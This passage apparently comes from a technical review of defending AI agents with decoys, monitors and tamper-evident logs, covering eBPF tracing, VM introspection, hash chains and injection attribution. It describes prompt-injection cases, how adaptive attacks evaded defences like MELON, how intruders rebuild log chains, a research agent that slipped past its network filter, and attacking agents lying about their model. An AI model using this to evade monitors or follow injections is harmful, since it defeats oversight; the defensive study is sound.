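Across 90 rounds of measurement, the average delay ranged from 0.2% to 3.5%, depending on the processor and the version. The 0.2% delay was smaller than the variation between rounds.

Agent-Warden doesn't distinguish attacks from ordinary work, because it gives the files an agent writes the same marker whether they are malicious or legitimate. Decoys could help distinguish them. If an unrelated program opens a planted credential file, the defender can check the program's marker to see whether it may have been acting on something the agent wrote. The markers disappear when the machine restarts, and they don't yet cover network connections. Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel, the eBPF system and the program that loads the monitor are trustworthy, and that the agent hasn't gained kernel-level rights.

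With only one marker, an investigator can't tell which of the agent's prompts led to an action. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each chain of model exchanges its own label and passes that label on to the processes, files and network connections that follow. Each independent prompt starts a new label, which refers back to any older label it replaces. This prevents everything the agent has touched from merging into a single chain.

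AgentLoupe was tested on two attacks and traced both back to the exchange that began them. In the first, an agent installed a scheduled job that opened a connection to the attacker when the system's scheduler later ran it. In the second, an agent wrote a hostile instruction into its file of standing instructions during one session and followed it in a later one. A language model that read the traces classified both attacks as threats, with confidences of 0.95 and 0.90.

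Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would have missed both links, but they leave a direct comparison for later work. They also haven't measured how often labels reach things unrelated to the attack or fail to reach things that were part of it. They compared the delays by running Claude Code five times on each task. The last column shows the complete system, and the column before it shows AgentLoupe without labels being passed on.

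| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe, labels not passed on | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a code repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

A monitor can't make a task faster, so the negative figure must be due to chance, and differences of a percentage point or two probably mean little. Passing on the labels seems to cause most of the delay in the last two tasks. Even an 8% delay would be acceptable in a decoy. An agent's running time can vary by much more than that when it repeats a task, so an attacker is unlikely to notice.

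### Watching from outside the virtual machine

AgentSight, Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe all depend on the kernel of the machine they watch, so an attacker who controls that kernel can falsify their records. In *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003), Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed moving the monitor out of the machine. The hypervisor controls each virtual machine's memory and devices, so a monitor working through it can read all of the machine's memory, detect when a program attempts certain sensitive operations, and pause the machine. Software inside the virtual machine can't reach the monitor as long as the hypervisor is secure. The infrastructure machine in the NEMESYS phone design was in a similar position.

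The drawback is that the monitor reads memory pages and processor registers, which aren't labelled with the names of programs or files. To check whether someone has altered a running login program, it must first locate that program in memory, which requires detailed knowledge of the monitored operating system. Garfinkel and Rosenblum's prototype, Livewire, used a modified tool for analysing crashed Linux systems for this. An intruder who changes the kernel's internal structures can make this reconstruction wrong, but still can't alter the monitor itself.

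For an agent, the monitor would have to reconstruct more than the list of processes and files, because even a perfect list doesn't contain the user's task or the injected instruction. That text is in the virtual machine's memory at some point, but the monitor would have to find it and link it to the right action.

One part of Livewire used ordinary commands inside the virtual machine to list the running programs, then compared that list with the programs it found in memory. If a program appeared only in memory, someone had probably hidden it. This worked especially well against rootkits, tools that hide an intruder's presence, because all the rootkits in the test could hide running programs. A defender could check an agent in the same way. If the framework's log contains three payments and the imitation bank received four, the unlogged payment needs investigating, even if nobody knows how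 the agent made it.

Livewire also stopped the kernel backdoors in the test by making sensitive parts of the kernel's memory read-only. This protection caused no measurable delay when nothing triggered it, but periodic scans of the machine caused delays that generally grew as the scans became more frequent. Scans can also miss an agent's shortest file operations.

*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) reports that researchers often choose to monitor a virtual machine from outside because software inside it has difficulty detecting the monitor. Garfinkel and Rosenblum, however, warned that timing could reveal the monitor. Outside monitoring still benefits a decoy because it leaves no monitoring program among the files that an agent or intruder can list.

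Observing an agent from outside its virtual machine requires a trustworthy hypervisor that can read the machine's memory. Some newer machines, called confidential virtual machines, use the processor to keep their memory secret from the host. *RealmEye* (2026) explains that the usual methods of introspection therefore fail. Airlock runs the agent in one confidential virtual machine and the monitor in another. The agent's machine can reach the disk and the network only through the monitor's machine, which checks and logs every request.

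Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock to keep its log intact even if an attacker controls the agent's kernel and the host. If the attacker also takes over the monitor's machine, earlier entries should survive. On a development board, Airlock reduced network throughput by 51% to 70% and the performance of file operations by less than 15%. The log records requests to the disk and network but not a full trace of the agent's computations. The defender has to trust the processor, its firmware and all the software in the monitor's machine.

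### Logs that reveal changes

Wherever the monitor is, it has to store its records, and an intruder may reach them later. A hash chain can reveal changes. A hash function *H* turns data of any length into a short digest, and nobody can practically find different data with the same digest. The digest of each record covers both the new event *e*(*i*) and the previous digest:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), *e*(*i*)).

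Changing one event therefore changes that event's digest and every later one. The invented example below uses numbers small enough to check by hand. Each event has a numerical code, and *h*(0) is 0. *H* multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the event's code and takes the remainder after dividing by 101. An intruder wants to replace event 2, in which the agent opened a planted login, with a harmless event whose code is 40.

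| Event | Code | Original digest | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads an email | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Agent opens the planted login | 35, changed to 40 | 18 | 23 |
| 3. Agent sends a message to an outside address | 58 | 83 | 17 |
| 4. Agent reports that the mail is sorted | 21 | 97 | 39 |

If the intruder changes only the event, recalculating the second digest gives 23, which doesn't match the stored value of 18. But an intruder who controls the machine can also recalculate the digests and store 12, 23, 17 and 39. The log is then consistent, so checking it doesn't expose the change. A better hash function doesn't prevent this, because the intruder can run it too. A real log would still use one, such as SHA-256, because anyone can cancel out a change in this simple version by adjusting a later event.

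To expose a rebuilt chain, the defender has to send digests to another machine while the log is growing. Suppose the digest after event 3 was 83, and the defender sent it before the intruder took control. The rebuilt log has 17 there, which doesn't match the copy. The intruder can still change any event logged since the last copy, such as event 4, because no digest on the other machine depends on it.

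*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a hash-chained log of 10,000 simulated events. When events at ten positions were edited, the hash chain alone revealed nine of the edits. It missed the edit to the last event, which had no later digest to check it against. The chain alone also revealed none of ten alternative histories with consistent digests, but comparing them with digests stored elsewhere revealed all ten.

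The complete system took a median of about 48 microseconds to record an event. At one event per second, up to 100 seconds of the log can still be altered if a digest is sent after every 100 events, and up to about 17 minutes if one is sent after every 1,000. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the digests on a blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events for the shorter interval. This lets organisations that don't trust each other check a log without agreeing on who should keep the digests. Bindschaedler's team considers a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's own investigations. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator keeps the append-only log.

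Each record in Agent Flight Recorder contains the tool call that the model proposed, the command that ran, its result, and digests of the documents the agent had used. In a simulated investigation of an injection, a text search of an ordinary log for security checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant. A search by field in Agent Flight Recorder's structured log returned only the relevant one. The researchers chose the investigation questions themselves and compared the system with a very plain log, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

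### Keys that change with every record

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, found a way to protect old records without constantly sending copies away. The logging machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine. Each record includes an authentication code, which the logging machine calculates from the record's digest and the current key *A*(*i*). It then derives the next key,

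*A*(*i* + 1) = *H*(*A*(*i*)),

and destroys the old one. Nobody can practically run a hash function backwards, so the current key doesn't reveal any earlier key. The trusted machine can derive all the keys from the first one and check every record.

Suppose the intruder in the four-event example takes over after event 3. The machine now holds only the key for event 4. The intruder can recalculate digests 2 and 3 but not their authentication codes, because the machine has destroyed both keys. The intruder can still delete the records but can't replace them with valid ones, and the trusted machine will detect the tampering at its next contact with the log. Records from event 4 onward may be false, because the intruder now controls what the machine writes.

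Schneier and Kelsey point out that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted one doesn't need this method, because it can send each record there as it writes it. A defender running a decoy on a company network will usually have such a connection. The changing keys are more useful for an agent on a laptop that is often offline, or as protection when the connection fails. In principle, they can also be combined with kernel monitoring, since *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes Nitro, a tamper-evident logging system that runs entirely in eBPF.

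### An intact log can be incomplete

Hash chains and changing keys make a log tamper-evident, so someone can still change it but a check will reveal the change. A tamper-resistant log is hard to change in the first place, for example because it is on write-once storage. A log can have both properties and still be incomplete. The framework's log of the build script could pass every check and contain no trace of the password theft, because the framework never recorded it.

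Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Ghosh claims completeness only for actions that cross the virtual machine's boundary, and writes that verifying a record shows that it is intact, "not that the job was correct or benign".

Even this limited claim holds only if the monitor covers every outbound route. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report of a research agent that reached an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses, which the agent's network filter didn't cover. InferD captured a harvester built to return stolen keys in an ordinary reply, which a log of outbound connections would also have missed.

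A defender can test part of this assumption before using a decoy. The decoy agent can perform a list of harmless actions, such as starting a program and contacting an imitation service, while the defender checks that each action appears in every log that should contain it. Numbering the records reveals any that disappear between the monitor and the store. These checks can't show whether the logs miss a type of action that isn't on the list, so the defender should also compare independent monitors, as in the example of the missing payment.

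If a monitor crashes and the agent continues, the log has a gap, possibly at the decisive moment. Livewire could prevent this by keeping the virtual machine paused until its monitor was working again, and Tracekit Box stops the job. Stopping an agent doing real work because of a logging fault may be expensive, but stopping a decoy loses only that run.

### The privacy cost of recording everything

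AgentSight and AgentLoupe copy decrypted model traffic, which contains much of what the agent reads. On a working agent, that traffic may include employees' emails, customers' details and any password that appears in a prompt. The log can then be as valuable to a thief as the accounts it is meant to protect.

Bindschaedler and colleagues reduce this risk by separating the hash chain from the content. The chain contains digests and basic details, such as the tool's name and the time. The system encrypts each event's content with a separate key, so an investigator given the keys to three events out of a thousand can confirm that those events belong to the chain without reading the rest. Anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read every event in it. Destroying that key makes the batch unreadable without breaking the chain, but the researchers leave open whether this satisfies data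 protection law. Their records also omit the model's reasoning, partly for privacy. Schneier and Kelsey's method also encrypts each entry, so an intruder who takes over the machine can't read older entries.

Real credentials are easier to protect than emails because an investigator rarely needs to know their exact values. Tracekit Box keeps the credentials it manages outside the virtual machine and records each use by the credential's name and destination. The defender does want a fake credential's exact value in the log, because it shows which decoy the credential came from.

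The mail and accounts in a decoy environment are invented, so the defender can record everything there and keep fewer logs from agents doing real work. Real personal data can still arrive from outside, as it did when a stranger's coding agent connected to a decoy model server.

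## From an alert to a known attack

A decoy alert doesn't show why the agent acted. If injected text caused the action, the defender still has to find it, work out what it does and check which other agents have read it.

In an invented example, a decoy agent sorts mail for an imaginary company. It reads 16 emails and then tries a fake login for a supplier's payment site. The defender freezes the agent and saves its context, memory and files, the exact text of every email, and the versions of the model and harness. With these records, the defender can repeat the run and change one thing at a time.

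### Finding the responsible input

The defender suspects the eleventh email, which is supposedly from an auditor. The defender runs the task 20 times in each of three set-ups, starting from a snapshot taken before any of the mail arrived.

| Emails the agent receives | Runs in which it tries the fake login |
|---|---|
| All 16 | 6 of 20 |
| All except the suspect email | 0 of 20 |
| All except a harmless email | 5 of 20 |

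If the suspect email made no difference, the six runs in the first two rows would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 40, and the chance of all six falling in the first row would be about 1%. Removing a harmless email changed little, so the effect doesn't come merely from a shorter mailbox.

Because the agent's behaviour varies, the defender would have learned very little from one run of each kind, and even five would be too few. If the agent tried the login in two of five runs with the email and in none of five without it, there would still be a 22% chance of both attempts falling in the runs with the email even if the email had no effect. If the agent tried the login equally often without the email, the cause would lie elsewhere, perhaps in a decoy that tempts honest agents. SkillSentry uses paired runs to make the same comparison for a whole skill.

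A defender who doesn't suspect a particular email can give the agent half the emails at a time. If the responsible email triggers the action in 30% of runs, nine runs with the half that contains it have a 96% chance of showing the action at least once. Four rounds of halving narrow 16 emails down to one in at most 36 runs, whereas testing each email separately would take 144. The defender can then delete sentences from the responsible email in the same way, until only the part that produces the action remains.

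Halving fails when the attacker has spread an instruction over several documents, as in CyberArk's example of the safe. *PromptLocate* (2025), a paper on finding injected text, describes a similar case in which an injection ran across three consecutive product reviews. A version of the method that checked segments in groups did better than one that checked each segment separately.

The agent's earlier reasoning can also mislead the investigator. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) warn in *CausalArmor* that a model may repeat a malicious action even after the injection is removed, because its earlier reasoning still justifies the action. Their system therefore blanks that reasoning too. An investigator can avoid the problem by starting from a snapshot taken before the suspect email arrived.

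CausalArmor replaces repeated runs with a calculation. For a proposed action *Y* and a piece of the context *X*, it measures how much *X* supports the action:

support of *X* = log *P*(*Y* with the full context) − log *P*(*Y* with *X* removed).

Suppose the agent tries the login with probability 0.30 given its full context, 0.001 without the suspect email and 0.28 without the user's request. The email's support is ln(0.30/0.001), or 5.7, and the request's is ln(0.30/0.28), or 0.07, so the action depends mainly on the email. CausalArmor divides these scores by the length of the action and intervenes when a piece of untrusted text scores higher than the user's request, with an adjustable margin.

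To save money, Kim and colleagues calculate the probabilities on a small model, Gemma 3 12B, instead of the agent's own. This ranks suspects quickly, but the defender should confirm the result on the model that misbehaved. *AttnTrace* (2025) includes such a check. After tracing malicious actions to poisoned texts in an agent's memory, the researchers removed those texts and found that the attacks rarely worked.

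### Rerunning without the user's task

The opposite test keeps the suspect text and removes the user's request. If the agent still makes the same call, the call came from the text. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this test as a live defence. At each step, it gives the model everything the tools have returned so far, but replaces the user's task with a neutral one, such as summarising the content and carrying out any instructions in it. It then compares the tool calls from this run with the agent's next real call and stops the agent if they match.

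The two runs may reach the malicious call at different times because the masked run has no user task to finish first. MELON therefore stores every call from the masked run and compares each new call from the real run with all of them. It compares meanings instead of exact wording, and for emails it compares only the recipients.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%, and the rate for the strongest of four attack types from 51.03% to 0.95%. The false alarm rate was 9.28%. The agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks (68.04%, down from 80.41%), and the second run roughly doubled the cost of model calls. Zhu and colleagues argue that all nine false alarms involved real risks, because the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. A company whose staff work that way would still have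 to deal with the alerts.

That false alarm rate is too high for monitoring every run. If 1 run in 10,000 contained an attack, only about 0.1% of the alerts would be correct. MELON is more useful after a decoy has raised an alert. Suppose five in six decoy alerts are real, as in the earlier table, and MELON recognises 98% of successful attacks, roughly the reduction it achieved against the strongest type of attack. If the two methods make independent errors, a match raises the chance of a real attack to about 98%, and it falls to about 10% if there is no match.

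MELON also systematically misses some attacks. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past it on three models. In 73% of them, the attacker achieved the goal through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase, so there was no malicious tool call to match. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, which suppresses most random variation. An investigator whose agent runs at a higher temperature should repeat both the normal and the masked run.

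*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea. The system keeps the user's task but rewrites the outside text so that it retains its information and no longer works as an instruction. It then asks the model for its next step again. The model should repeat a tool call that the user's task supports and drop one that was injected. Before each comparison, the system restores the original history up to that step, because two runs might otherwise diverge for unrelated reasons. An investigator can use the same technique.

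AttriGuard stopped every attack in a fixed test set on four models and two benchmarks. Task completion fell by about 3%, and the agent used about twice as many tokens. AttriGuard doesn't cover attacks that work only through written replies, or tasks in which the user asks the agent to follow instructions in an outside document.

### Comparing the attack with other runs

Once the defender knows the cause, they check whether the attack is new and whether it has reached real agents. Chronological logs are hard to compare because, as *AgentTrails* (2026) points out, runs may repeat calls, skip steps or take different branches. *AgentTrails* converts each log into a graph that connects a result to the later calls that used it. In the mail example, the graph would link the auditor's email to the payment site's login, however many other emails the agent read in between. The defender can look for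 the same link in records of earlier attacks.

The defender should start by searching production logs for the reduced text, the sender and any outside address. An exact search finds only copies, so the defender should also look for the same sequence of actions. A match on the text shows that an agent read the injection, and the tool calls that followed show whether it obeyed.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) looks for unusual sequences of tool calls without needing an example of the attack. It uses the tool calls of normal runs, collected from a network gateway, to work out which tools normally follow which. It then splits each run into short units and has a language model write rules for when each unit is appropriate. One of the test agents sends patients to hospital departments. A run is abnormal if the agent recommends a department before it has looked up the symptoms, or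 if it follows the usual order but sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

The researchers tested this agent and another that handles purchasing requests. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis found 96.3% of the abnormal clinic runs and 93.3% of the abnormal purchasing runs. The published scores are consistent with 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs per agent, with false alarms on 10 normal clinic runs (3.3%) and 21 normal purchasing runs (7%). In a technology company's internal security exercise, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 manipulated sequences. In one, a hidden payload in a configuration file made an agent write its report before checking its findings. Liu and colleagues give no running costs and no false alarm rate for that exercise.

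The method suits these agents because their workflows are nearly fixed. It would probably do worse on a coding agent, which can solve one task in several ways and does most of its work through a single shell tool. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) also notes that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario, and it cites another detector trained on sequences, which flagged 66.7% of harmless runs. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a lightweight classifier to allow or block the clear cases, based on where each value in a call came from, so a language model only has to compare the unclear calls with the user's request.

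A false alarm rate of a few percent is tolerable in a search that follows an alert. If the defender narrows the search to 400 runs that read mail from the same sender, a 3.3% rate produces about 13 false matches, which a person can read in an afternoon.

The finished record should contain the reduced text, the action it causes, how often it works on each model, the outside addresses and the sequence of calls. The defender can use this record to test new models. A filter that blocks only this wording will help little against the next version of the attack, so the defender should also restrict the action, for example by requiring approval before the agent logs in to a new payment site.

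### Identifying the intruder's model and harness

If the intruder is an AI agent attacking a decoy service, the defender can also try to identify its software. *Say Shibboleth* does this with services that withhold something valuable until the visitor supplies revealing information. For example, an imitation deployment server releases keys only after the client names its model and writes several log entries.

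In 32% of runs, agents first gave at least one false name, usually that of a retired model or a placeholder. The researchers ignore such names and accept the first plausible one that remains, which was correct in 89% of runs. When no plausible name remains, they compare short letter sequences in the agent's writing with samples from known models. Another service identifies the harness, the program that runs the model, by observing how long it waits before abandoning a slow request, whether it sends requests in parallel, and which passwords it hides from the model.

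| Evidence | Correct identifications | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Model's declared name | 84% to 90% | 15 models, three services |
| Model's writing alone | 36% to 54% | 15 models, two services |
| Name and writing combined | 90% to 92% | 15 models, two services |
| Harness's behaviour | 92% | Four harnesses, one service |
| Declared name, agent told to lie | 8% | Six models, one service, one task |
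| Writing, agent told to lie | 77% | Six models, one service, one task |

The ranges for writing include tests on harnesses and tasks that the classifier had not seen. Random guessing among 15 models would be right about 7% of the time, so writing alone is informative, but it is weak evidence for a single attack. The last row comes from an easier test, because the classifier had already seen all six models, the harnesses and the task. A small live deployment also recorded a self-declared model and harness from outside the test set.

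The result identifies software that many unrelated attackers use. It can help link two intrusions or choose a model for reproducing one. It doesn't help identify who wrote an injection that arrived by email, because the only agent the defender observes in that case is the company's own.

### How many decoys an attack has to reach

An investigation can begin only if the attack reaches a decoy. Suppose that it reaches each deployment independently with probability *p*. By the same formula as for repeated runs, the chance that at least one of *d* decoys sees it is

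1 − (1 − *p*)ᵈ.

The last column of the table shows the case where the injection hijacks a decoy agent in only 20% of runs, so each decoy raises an alert with probability 0.2 × *p*.

| Chance of reaching each deployment | Decoys for a 95% chance of contact | Decoys for a 95% chance of an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14,978 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 149,786 |

Few companies could run 2,995 full decoy environments, but 30 companies with 100 each could do so together if they shared their findings.

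The defender may also want to know how many real agents an attack reaches first. If decoys are a share *f* of a large number of equally exposed agents, and the attacker contacts them in random order, the first decoy is on average contact number 1/*f*. The average number of real agents before it is

1/*f* − 1 = (1 − *f*)/*f*.

With *f* at 2%, that is 49 agents, but in about 5% of campaigns the attacker would reach 149 or more real agents first.

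An injection may not hijack every agent it reaches. If decoys and real agents are equally susceptible, the attacker hijacks 49 real agents on average before the first decoy raises an alert. But if the injection hijacks a deliberately susceptible decoy in 60% of runs and a production agent in 5%, the average falls to 49 × 5/60, or about four. This is a strong argument for susceptible decoys, provided attackers can't recognise them.

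Neither formula holds for targeted attacks. An attacker who wants to rob one company sends the email to that company's payment agent, so decoys elsewhere won't receive it, however many there are. Agents also aren't equally exposed, so the share of decoys doesn't determine how many real agents the attack reaches before a decoy. Even a mass campaign can violate the assumption of independence. If all 2,995 decoys are on one mailing list and the attacker has a 0.1% chance of using that list, the chance of reaching any decoy is 0.1%, rather than the 95% that independence would give. Against targeted attacks, the defender needs decoys inside the working agent, because the injection has to go there.

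### When attackers adapt

Attackers who learn about a defence can design around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. They used automated methods that propose, score and revise attacks, as well as a competition with more than 500 participants. Over 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

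MELON was one of the 12. On Llama 3.3 70B, an automated search reached a 76% attack success rate without knowing how MELON worked, because it happened to find injections that acted only in the real run. With full knowledge of the defence, the search reached 95%. He and colleagues later tested their own system, AttriGuard, with an adapted version of the same attack framework. The attack success rate was 6.6% on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for other defences. They say that AttriGuard isn't provably robust.

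None of the 12 defences used decoy tools or planted credentials. The closest was Data Sentinel, which uses what Nasr and colleagues call a honeypot prompt. It instructs a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and flags the text as a likely injection if the model doesn't repeat the key. The attackers bypassed it in every case. But Data Sentinel filters text before the agent acts, so its failure doesn't show how often a hijacked agent would avoid a fake credential.

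The study does show that a defence's success against a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that it will stop a determined attacker, and this applies to decoys too. The MELON result is particularly relevant because the search evaded a hidden test without having any information about it. A search for the most reliable route to the real payment tool might likewise produce injections that bypass every decoy, because decoys aren't on the shortest route. AgentShield's adaptive test didn't examine this possibility because it used no automatically optimised attacks.

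Decoys have an advantage over filters against attackers who rely on trial and error. The automated attacks on filters received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, whereas a silent decoy gives the attacker no useful feedback. Repeated attempts on a live system also risk detection. If each attempt had a 2% chance of touching a decoy, 250 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of raising at least one alert. Decoys lose this advantage if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the agent that includes the same decoys.

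Knowing that decoys exist helps an attacker less than knowing how to recognise them. *Say Shibboleth* cites an attacking agent that correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed specific clues, and in 19% without them. Heavy-handed questions can also give a decoy away. A standard prompt injection asking attacking agents for their model's name produced the right answer in none of 30 runs, and the agents recognised the injection as hostile. Asking for the name as part of the connection procedure got it in 14 of 15 runs.

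### Rotating decoys and sharing findings

*Say Shibboleth* calls deception a "depreciating asset" because each technique becomes less effective as it becomes public. The paper uses language models to design new traps, attack them, interview the attacking agents afterwards and revise the design. There seems to be no published measurement of how quickly attackers learn to avoid a decoy, so nobody can say how often a company should replace one. It is safest to assume that an attacker who has set off a decoy now knows about it.

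Every new decoy needs its own test for false alarms, so replacing decoys often leaves less data for each test. If a company whose agents do 2,000 tasks a day changed all its decoys weekly, it would have only 14,000 runs for each set, too few to bring the upper limit on the false alarm rate below about 0.027%. It can avoid this by testing the next set silently while the current one is in use. The service that watches for a fake credential should keep watching after the credential is gone from the agent's files, since a thief may try it months later.

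Sharing a finding helps other companies recognise the attack, but it can also reveal the decoy. The defender can publish the injected text and the attacker's addresses while withholding the decoy's name and location and the value of the fake credential. But if the attacker gave each recipient a slightly different text, they can tell from the published wording which recipient reported it. Publishing only the reduced part of the text lowers this risk. The risk is also lower if the defender finds the same text in production logs, because the report could then have come from a real agent.

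Delaying a warning to protect a decoy also leaves other companies exposed. If a campaign hijacks ten of their agents a day, a week's delay may allow 70 more hijackings. A fake login takes minutes to replace, so the defender should usually share what it caught at once. An imitation company with months of invented correspondence is harder to rebuild, so its operator might first warn a few trusted companies and publish after preparing a replacement.
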